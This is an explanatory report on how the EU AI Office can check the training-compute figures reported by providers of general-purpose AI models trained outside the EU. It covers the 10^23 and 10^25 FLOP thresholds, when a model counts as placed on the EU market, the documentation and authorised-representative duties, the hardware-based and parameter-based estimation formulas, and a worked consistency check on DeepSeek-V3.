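# How the EU AI Office can check compute claims for AI models trained outside the EU

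## The compute threshold and the bodies that enforce it

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. Many of these models are trained outside the EU by companies in the United States and China. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must usually document how much computation the training took. If it took more than 10^25 operations, the model normally falls under the chapter's strictest duties.

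The Official Journal of the European Union publishes the binding text of the AI Act. EU legislators last amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the old and new wording on one page in a redline, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The redline is convenient to work from but has no official standing.

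### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, as it processes a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which measures speed rather than the total amount of work.

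An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimates the training compute of a language model with one billion parameters. The model's developer had reported 370,000 hours of chip time on H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The annex assumes that the chips ran at half their peak speed, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a run of that size cost tens of millions of euros at the time.

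The Commission counts training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which under *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) includes all activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The broader count is harder to check. A developer may generate synthetic data months before the main training run, on other machines and under another job name, and an auditor who checks only the main run will miss it.

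The legislators who wrote the EU AI Act wanted to single out models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They used training compute as a measure partly because it is available much earlier than a full picture of what a model can do. According to Recital 111, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only once it is on the market and in use. Developers have to reserve their chips before training starts, so they can know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, according to Recital 112. Compute is also a single number that rises with both the size of the model and the amount of training data, so the Commission does not have to set a separate threshold for each.

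The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". A developer can spend 10^24 FLOP on a model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or predicts the weather, so high compute does not guarantee generality. The more serious problem for enforcement is that, as algorithms improve, later developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must therefore amend the threshold when the state of the art requires it. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk by individual decision, whatever its compute. The text as amended in July 2026 still sets the threshold at the original 10^25 FLOP.

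For a regulator checking a claim after the fact, compute has an advantage over a capability score. A benchmark result depends on how the tester prompts the model and which tools the model can use, whereas the number of operations in a training run is fixed once the run ends. A run on thousands of chips also leaves invoices and electricity readings behind.

### The two thresholds

The lower threshold helps to decide whether the chapter applies. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before release. It includes no compute figure, so the Commission's guidelines add that a model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate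 language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission raised it to 10^23 because the models below that level in its reference set came from academic groups and research non-profits, which had trained them for research only. The threshold is not strict, since a narrow model above it can fall outside the definition and an unusually general model below it can fall inside. The Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

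When the guidelines came out in July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 possibly above it. The count is old by now, but it still shows that for more than a third of the candidates, a specialist group could not establish from outside whether they were above the threshold.

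Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets the upper threshold at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. A general-purpose model that exceeds it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which make it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The provider can contest this but must supply the evidence. A provider is the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge.

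Every provider of a general-purpose model owes some things. It must write technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it. Crossing 10^25 adds a good deal:

- The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it.
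- It must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole Union.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it sits on, against cyberattack.

The Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's lifecycle, and it must publish a list of models with systemic risk. This costs providers money and invites scrutiny, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute has a reason to report 9 × 10^24.

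The temptation to understate compute is greater for developers who release their models under a free and open-source licence. If they meet the conditions, which include publishing the model's parameters, they do not have to produce the technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. Both exemptions end once the model counts as a systemic risk. A foreign open-source developer that reports a figure below 10^25 may therefore not have to give the AI Office any compute documentation. The Office may then have the least documentation for the claims that most need checking.

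Providers well above the threshold also have a reason to under-report compute, though a weaker one. When a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25, so a lower figure helps the provider's case. But a provider whose model clearly performs at the frontier gains little from a low figure, because the Commission can classify the model on other grounds. Providers gain most from under-reporting when their model is close to the threshold and its capabilities are debatable.

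### Who enforces the rules

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that the member states and the Commission share enforcement of the EU AI Act as a whole. However, *Article 88* of the Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office.

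The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal personality. Article 3(47) describes it as a "function" of the Commission and states that any reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission. A national regulator that doubts a model's compute figure cannot open its own case against the provider under this chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, it can ask the AI Office to request information on its behalf when it needs that information for its supervisory work.

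The Office works with three advisory bodies: the European AI Board, an advisory forum, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel matters most for compute because it can send the Commission a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a particular model that allows the Commission to use its powers.

Those powers are to request information, to evaluate the model itself, to require measures up to and including withdrawal from the market, and to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held with providers since 2025, and to keep the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office will therefore probably discuss a doubtful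 compute figure with the provider before making a formal decision.

The 2026 amendments also gave the Office a larger role over AI systems, the finished products that companies build from models. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists on-site inspections among the powers in the new Articles 75a to 75d. These powers are for supervising systems, and it would be a mistake to assume they also apply to models.

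### When the rules took effect

The duties came a year before the means to enforce them.

- On 2 August 2025 the duties of model providers began to apply. The Commission could already classify models as systemic risks from that day, but it could not yet fine anyone.
- On 27 July 2026 Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force, three days after its publication.
- On 2 August 2026 the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began to apply.
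- By 2 August 2027 providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply as well.

The amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the dates for model providers. The 2027 deadline for older models currently limits compute checks, because their providers still have some months to put their documentation in order. Until then, the AI Office may have no complete compute figure to examine.

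### The records behind a figure, and where they are

A compute claim is the training-compute figure that a provider reports, together with the method and inputs behind it. The inputs can be the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, or the size of the model and the amount of training data. Anyone checking the claim needs the training records that these quantities came from. Who holds those records depends on how the developer got its chips, such as whether it rented them.

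| Training record | What it can show | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Training configurations | Size of the model, amount of data, planned length of the run | Developer |
| Job logs | Which chips worked on which run, when, and how efficiently | Developer; the cloud company may keep its own coarser logs |
| Hardware inventories | Number and type of chips on site | Owner of the chips, often the cloud company |
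| Cloud bills | Chip-hours that the developer paid for | Cloud company, with a copy at the developer |
| Power readings | Electricity that the building or hall drew over time | Data-centre operator |

Outside companies' records are harder for a developer to falsify than its own, because someone else wrote them for other purposes, but they are less detailed. A bill for six million chip-hours does not show how many of those hours went into a particular model and how many went into failed experiments or serving customers, and a power reading shows even less. Only the developer's own configurations and job logs link the computation to a particular model. Where the developer also owns the chips and runs the building, as some of the largest developers do, the electricity supplier's records may be the only outside ones.

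Suppose a company in Singapore rents chips in Malaysia, trains a model there, and offers it over the internet to customers in Lyon. All the duties above apply to the company, because Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place a model on the EU market wherever they are established. But every record in the table is in Asia. Unless the open-source exemption applies, the company must have a representative in the EU who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. The provider wrote that documentation, including the compute claim, and the logs and bills that would confirm or refute the claim remain with the provider and its suppliers. Article 53(3) requires the provider to cooperate with the Commission, but it does not require this of the cloud company that rented out the chips or the operator that metered the power.

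## When a model trained abroad falls under the Act

The Singapore company has duties under the Act because it has customers in Lyon. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, so the company would have the same duties if it had trained the model in Texas or Shenzhen. Before the AI Office can question anyone about compute, it has to establish that the model is on that market and who put it there. This takes minutes for a chatbot with paying users in Paris, but it can take up most of the dispute when a developer keeps its model in-house or shares it with a few dozen partners.

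### The market test

Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available on the EU market. Article 3(10) defines "making available" as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The definition sets no minimum number of customers. It does require a supply, which makes it hard to apply to models that never leave their developer. It also requires a commercial activity, which may exclude some academic releases.

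The Act covers AI systems on wider grounds than it covers models. Under Article 2(1)(c), a foreign company's AI system falls under the Act if people use its output in the EU. That provision does not mention models, and neither does the definition of "putting into service", which includes systems that a company supplies for its own use. A foreign model provider therefore falls under the Act only if it places its model on the EU market.

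The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines list nine examples of placing a model on the market. A developer can do this by first offering the model in the EU through an API (which lets a customer's software send requests to the model), a cloud service, a software library, a public repository for downloads or a physical copy. The other examples are copying the model onto a customer's own servers, building it into a web chatbot or a mobile app, and certain kinds of internal use. The examples are indicative, and the Commission intends to assess each case on its facts.

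The provider may be a different company from the one that trained the model. If a bank in Frankfurt pays an American laboratory to train a model and then releases it under its own name, the bank is the provider, but the laboratory keeps the training records.

| Case | Does the chapter on general-purpose models apply? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained in the United States and sold by API in the EU | Yes | Articles 2(1)(a) and 3(9); Recital 97 |
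| Open weights uploaded from China | Yes, if the upload is part of a commercial activity | Articles 2(1)(a) and 3(10); Recital 97 |
| Model used only inside its developer | Disputed; the Commission says yes for some uses | Article 3(10); Recital 97; the guidelines |
| Release limited to chosen partners | Yes, if a partner receives it on the EU market and the release goes beyond pre-market testing | Articles 3(10) and 2(8) |
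| Licence excludes the EU, but another company builds the model into an EU product | Yes, and that other company becomes the provider | The guidelines, applying Articles 3(3) and 3(10) |

### API access and open weights

Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways to place a model on the market. An American developer therefore becomes a provider on the day it opens its API to EU customers, even if the model stays on a server in the United States and a firm in Madrid only sends it text and receives answers.

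A Chinese developer that uploads a model's weights (its learned parameters) to a public repository is also a provider, even if it charges nothing. The company that runs the repository is not. The developer could argue that the upload was not part of a commercial activity. That argument is plausible for a university group that publishes weights alongside a paper, but weak for a company that gives a model away to win customers for its paid services.

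### Models that stay inside the developer

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before its release. Some models may never be released, and Pistillo regards it as an open question whether the Act covers them.

In the Commission's view, a developer places a model on the market by using it internally if that use is essential to a product or service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. On this reading, a Texas consultancy that relies on its own model to write reports for clients in Milan has placed the model on the EU market, even though the clients never use it themselves.

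The obvious objection is that Article 3(10) requires a supply, and a company using its own model supplies it to nobody. Guidelines cannot widen the Act. Recital 97 gives the Commission some support. Under it, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Those conditions would be pointless if internal use could never bring a model under the Act, but a recital is only an aid to interpretation.

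Two exclusions also help the developer. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's reading is easiest to defend where the developer uses the model internally to serve customers, and much harder to defend where the model only helps researchers build the next model.

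In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission does not require the developer to count the larger model's training compute. A foreign developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that it keeps in-house and sell only a distilled version in the EU. The developer would have no duty to report that 10^26 FLOP unless the AI Office could show that the in-house model is itself on the market.

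### A release to chosen partners

Releasing a model to a handful of partners can bring it under the Act, since one supply on the EU market satisfies Article 3(10). If every partner is outside the EU and uses the model there, the developer has probably not placed it on the EU market. If one partner is a company in Munich, the developer's best remaining argument is that the partners are only testing the model. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the Act, but not testing in real-world conditions.

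Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known test case. Anthropic, a US developer, announced the model in April 2026 but held it back from general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Anthropic gave the preview to 12 US technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, under Project Glasswing. Another 40 organisations, which Anthropic did not name, received it.

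Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, leaves open whether the EU had any remit and says that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for testing if it needed to. That second point is debatable, because the partners were using the preview to find and repair flaws in real software, which looks more like using a product than testing one. While 40 recipients remain anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether any of them received the model in the EU.

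Public reports do not indicate that the AI Office could use the model that spring. The Office was in regular contact with Anthropic, but the Commission did not answer when asked whether it had access. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that in mid-April the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed only that the Commission had received "certain information". The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that in May he said weeks of attempts to get access had failed.

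Regnier pointed to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic had signed it, and Regnier said that signatories must assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". He did not claim that the model was on the EU market. The code gives the Commission a way to start a conversation about an unreleased model, but only with companies that have signed.

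Around the end of May, Anthropic offered the model to a different body, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, which has no part in enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that a US export order had then cut ENISA off. By 10 September, ENISA was testing a successor, Mythos 5, but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

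By then the Commission's enforcement powers had applied for more than five weeks. Regnier nevertheless attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention a formal demand. According to press reports, the talks were about security testing, not training compute. If the AI Office had wanted a compute figure for Mythos Preview in April, it would first have had to show that Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market, and Anthropic held the list of recipients that could have settled that question.

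### When the licence excludes the EU

Suppose an American developer publishes a model under a licence that forbids its use in the EU. A software company in Toronto builds the model into an accounting product that it sells in Italy. The Commission considers that the model reaches the EU market when the product does. The American developer would normally be the provider of the model, even though it never dealt with an EU customer. But if it has excluded distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including integration into products meant for that market, the Toronto company becomes the provider of the model as well as of its own product.

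The Commission does not explain how much the developer must do to make the exclusion clear. A sentence in the licence may be enough, or the developer may also have to block downloads from the EU.

The Toronto company now owes technical documentation, including a compute figure, for a training run it had no part in. It can look for a figure published by the developer or try to estimate one, but it can learn only the model's size from the weights, not how much data the developer trained it on. Providers must give certain information to companies building on their models, but compute is not on the list in the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines, which includes intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, integration requirements and the origin of the training data. A developer that has kept out of the EU market does not have to provide even this information.

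The Commission has thought about missing compute figures for a neighbouring case, that of a company that modifies someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If it can neither know nor estimate the original figure, a fixed number replaces it:

- If the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
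- For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These fallback limits can be much stricter than the real ones. If a model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, but a company that cannot find out becomes one at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Modifiers therefore have a reason to press the original developer for the training compute. Modifiers that become providers have to document only their own changes, so the AI Office learns the compute used for the modification but not necessarily for the original run.

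The guidelines contain no such fallback for the Toronto company, which integrated the model unchanged. The company cannot use the open-source exemption either, because a licence that forbids use in the EU is not free and open-source by the Commission's definition. The AI Office then has to deal with a provider that has no training records, while the company that has them is not a provider of the model and has no duty to cooperate with the Office under Article 53(3).

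### When the duty to notify arises

The two-week period for notifying the Commission under Article 52(1) can start as soon as it is known that a model will meet the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the deadline can fall before release, or even before training. The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before they start the large pre-training run. If a developer that plans to sell in the EU decides on 1 March to start a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 April, it must notify the Commission by 15 March.

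A developer whose first estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting training compute, including after release. If it releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The duty arises then, or earlier if the developer could foresee crossing the threshold.

Read strictly, the Act does not require a developer to notify before release. It defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes development work before that point. The Commission's reading, that the duty can begin earlier, fits Article 52(1) better, since the phrase "will be met", which refers to the threshold, would have little use if the duty began only at release. Recital 112, on developers knowing their compute in advance, also supports the Commission's reading.

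Even on the European Commission's reading, the duty to notify depends on a plan to enter the EU market. In its questions and answers on the Code of Practice, the Commission describes the models that providers must notify as those "to be placed on the EU market". A foreign developer with no such plan can train a model of any size without notifying the Commission. If it finishes training in January and decides in June to open its API to EU customers, the two-week notification period presumably starts with the June decision. The AI Office would need the developer's internal plans to prove that the decision came earlier.

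Early notification makes a provider's compute claim easier to check. The provider must state its estimate and how it arrived at it, at a time when it doesn't yet know how well the model will perform or how the final total will compare with the threshold. If the provider later reports a much lower number in its documentation, the AI Office can ask what changed.

### Models on the market before August 2025

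The August 2027 deadline in Article 111(3) applies only to models released before 2 August 2025. Developers that were already training a model with systemic risk on that date and planned to release it in the EU had until 16 August 2025 to notify the Commission.

The extra time may also cover new versions of older models. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on the same large pre-training run as one model, whether the work happens before or after release, and applies the 2027 deadline to an older model throughout its life. A provider could therefore release a heavily improved version in autumn 2026 and still claim the later deadline, if that version is built on a pre-training run whose first product was on the EU market before August 2025. A new pre-training run produces a new model, for which the provider must comply at once.

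A product name does not reliably show whether the model behind it is newly trained. A developer can give an old base model a new version number, or train a new one from scratch and keep the name. The AI Office would need the training configurations and job logs to tell which happened, but until August 2027 a provider can answer that its documentation is not yet due.

### The authorised representative

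Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint its representative before it places a model on the market. The appointment must be in writing, and the AI Office can ask for a copy in an official EU language. Under this mandate the representative has four tasks:

- It verifies that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties.
- It keeps a copy of that documentation, with the provider's contact details, for ten years after the model reaches the market.
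- It gives the AI Office, on a reasoned request, all the information needed to demonstrate compliance.
- It cooperates with the AI Office and national authorities in any action they take over the model.

The AI Office can address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it, so it can send a question about a compute figure to Dublin without first contacting an office in Hangzhou. The representative's answer will depend on what the provider passes on. The provider must enable the representative to do its job, but the ten-year rule covers the technical documentation, and Article 54 sets no retention period for the job logs and bills behind it. For a model released in September 2026, the representative must still have the compute claim in August 2036, when the provider may have already deleted the records that could confirm it.

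Article 54 does not expressly require the representative to recalculate anything. The representative can confirm that the documentation contains a figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP without being able to tell whether the figure is true. But if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. A representative that asked for the basis of a compute figure and got no answer might have such a reason. The provider chooses the representative and presumably pays it, so the AI Office should not expect many such warnings.

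Some open-source developers need no representative. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission accepts conditions such as crediting the developer, and proportionate safety restrictions. It does not accept licences for research or non-commercial use only, or licences that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. It also does not accept models available only on the developer's own platform if users have to pay or watch advertisements there. Many models advertised as open may fail these conditions, in which case their foreign providers need a representative.

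An open-source developer does not have to publish its training compute to qualify for the exemption. If a developer in China claims the exemption for a model that it estimates took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the AI Office has to ask the developer for the calculation.

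## What a compute claim contains and how it can be cross-checked

If the AI Office has the inputs behind a compute claim, including details of the chips, the model and its data, it can redo the calculation in a few minutes and check whether the provider's numbers are consistent. They can still be false, since the provider supplied all of them.

### What a provider must document

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, which Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to keep up to date. Providers must document the computational resources used for training (for example in FLOP), the training time, "other relevant details related to the training", and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The annex also covers the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of data points.

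Some of these entries are less useful for checking compute than they appear. A training time of 90 days is little help without the number of chips. The number of data points can understate the amount of data processed, because developers often train on the same data several times. A provider that does not know its energy consumption may estimate it from the compute, and the energy figure then cannot be used to check the compute figure.

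The Code of Practice fills part of this gap with its Model Documentation Form, a template that signatories can use to record the Annex XI information in one place. The form covers the compute and energy figures, the method used to obtain each, and training time in both calendar days and hardware days (the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran). The AI Office can use the hardware days and chip type to make its own rough compute estimate. The form also marks which entries are for the AI Office, which for national authorities and which for companies that build on the model. Providers that have not signed the code must still supply the Annex XI information, but can choose the format.

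The provider keeps the completed form until the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, however, the provider must also send a notification without being asked. The European Commission expects the notification to state the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and to describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations.

| Information | Source of the duty | When it reaches the AI Office |
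|---|---|---|
| Training compute, training time and energy | Annex XI | On request |
| Architecture, number of parameters, number of data points | Annex XI | On request |
| Compute to two significant figures, with the estimation method | Article 52(1), as the Commission reads it | Within two weeks, for models that meet or will meet the threshold |
| Job logs, cloud bills, power readings | No routine duty to submit them | Only if the Office asks for them specifically |

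*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends that providers also state the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the duration of training and the basic architecture, so that the regulator can recalculate the compute figure straight away. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. In its guidelines, the Commission asks only for the figure and a description of the method, so the Office will often have to request the inputs if it wants them.

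### What counts as training compute

Under the Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold, a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The annex to the Commission's guidelines gives examples of compute that counts and compute that doesn't, with a note that the exclusions may change as the technology does.

| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
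|---|---|
| Pre-training, the main run on a large body of data | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other later training that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
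| Evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Training a parent model that the developer then distils | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. Suppose a model generates ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 37 billion parameters for each token, and the developer keeps one trillion of the tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this step takes 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the tokens the developer kept takes about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less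 than a third as much. A provider that calculates compute only from the tokens in its training set would leave out the compute used to generate the data.

Recital 111 names synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts, so the Commission's reading has better legal support than that of Erben and colleagues, who would leave it out altogether. They acknowledge what the recital says, but argue that the data keeps its value for other models, so generating it is closer to preparing a dataset than to training. The compute is also hard to count, because two developers may discard very different shares of what they generate, and a developer that buys the outputs of someone else's closed model cannot see how much compute produced them.

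The two approaches also give different totals for a model assembled from others. If a developer trains five models with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each and combines their parameters into one larger model, the Commission would add up the compute, which gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the combined model over the threshold. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the five, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, but had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

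The exclusion for research leaves much to the provider's judgement. For example, a developer may abandon a training run after two months, go back to a copy of the model saved after the first month, and continue from there with different settings. The first month's compute counts because it contributed directly to the final parameters, but the second month's probably does not if the engineers kept only what they learned from it. The AI Office would need the job logs to tell the two months apart.

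### The two formulas

The guidelines let providers choose any method of estimation and describe two common ones. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second. If the developer used several types of chip, H is their average, weighted by the number of each type.
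- U is the hardware utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved on average.

If the number of chips changed during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results.

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, is the weak point in estimating training compute. For language models it is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. An outsider who knows the chips and the hours but not the utilisation can therefore only place the total within a threefold range.

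Providers can also measure utilisation in different ways. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, and the Commission does not require them to count the repeated work. Utilisation figures read from the chips' activity counters will include this work, while figures calculated from the number of tokens processed per second will not.

The second method, which the Commission calls architecture-based and Erben and colleagues call parameter-based, ignores the chips and starts from the model:

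C ≈ 6 × P × D

- C is again the training compute, in FLOP.
- P is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token.
- D is the number of tokens processed in training.

The factor of six comes from the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more, for a total of six.

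The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they give the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many small sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Erben and colleagues therefore count only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Using the total number in the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold, although training the model probably took only about a third of the threshold.

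D needs similar care. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on 61 billion tokens but went through them 164 times, so D is about ten trillion. An official who used the dataset size from the documentation would get a result 164 times too low. In another pair of examples from the guidelines, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP) than a model six times larger (7.5 × 10^22 FLOP), because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens rather than 3.3 trillion.

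The formula leaves out the compute used for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. They consider the simple formula good enough in most cases, and recommend the detailed version where the hardware-based estimate differs a lot.

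### A check on DeepSeek-V3

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to use both methods. DeepSeek (2024) did in its technical report on V3, which gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data and 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. The architecture-based method gives:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip-hours come to about 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Dividing the compute by this figure gives 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which the guidelines put at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The implied utilisation is about 33%, well inside the usual range.

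A slightly better comparison leaves out the 119,000 hours DeepSeek spent teaching the model to handle longer texts and the 5,000 hours of post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), because the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training. That leaves 2.664 million hours and a utilisation of about 35%. Other figures in the report agree. DeepSeek gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which also comes to 2.664 million hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. On its cluster of 2,048 chips, that would take about 54 days, consistent with the reported time of less than two months.

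DeepSeek did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers. This does not change the 3.3 × 10^24 figure, because the Commission counts every operation equally whatever the number format. But the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers is about twice the peak used to calculate the 33%, and measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation is only about 17%. Because the run mixed formats, neither percentage is exactly right. An official who applied the 33% to the 8-bit peak would get 6.6 × 10^24, double the correct figure. A provider that reports utilisation should therefore also state which peak speed it used.

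A false claim can fail this test. If DeepSeek had reported only 500,000 chip-hours for the same model and data, each chip would have had to run at nearly twice its 16-bit peak speed, which is impossible, or at over 90% of its 8-bit peak, which is far above what developers achieve.

A developer could pass this check with false figures by changing tokens and chip-hours in proportion, because the check tests only the ratio between them. For example, if a developer trained on 29.6 trillion tokens for 5.3 million chip-hours but reported half of each, the implied utilisation would be the same. The agreement for V3 therefore shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but not that they are true.

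The chip-hours are more useful than the agreement itself because they set an upper limit on the compute. Even if all 2.788 million hours had run at the full 16-bit peak speed, the total would have been about 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 threshold. With 8-bit numbers, the chips would have had to average more than half of the 8-bit peak speed to reach the threshold. If DeepSeek reported all of its hours and the right type of chip, V3 very probably stayed below the threshold, whether or not the token count is accurate. For a claim of this kind, the AI Office could focus mainly on checking the chip-hours.

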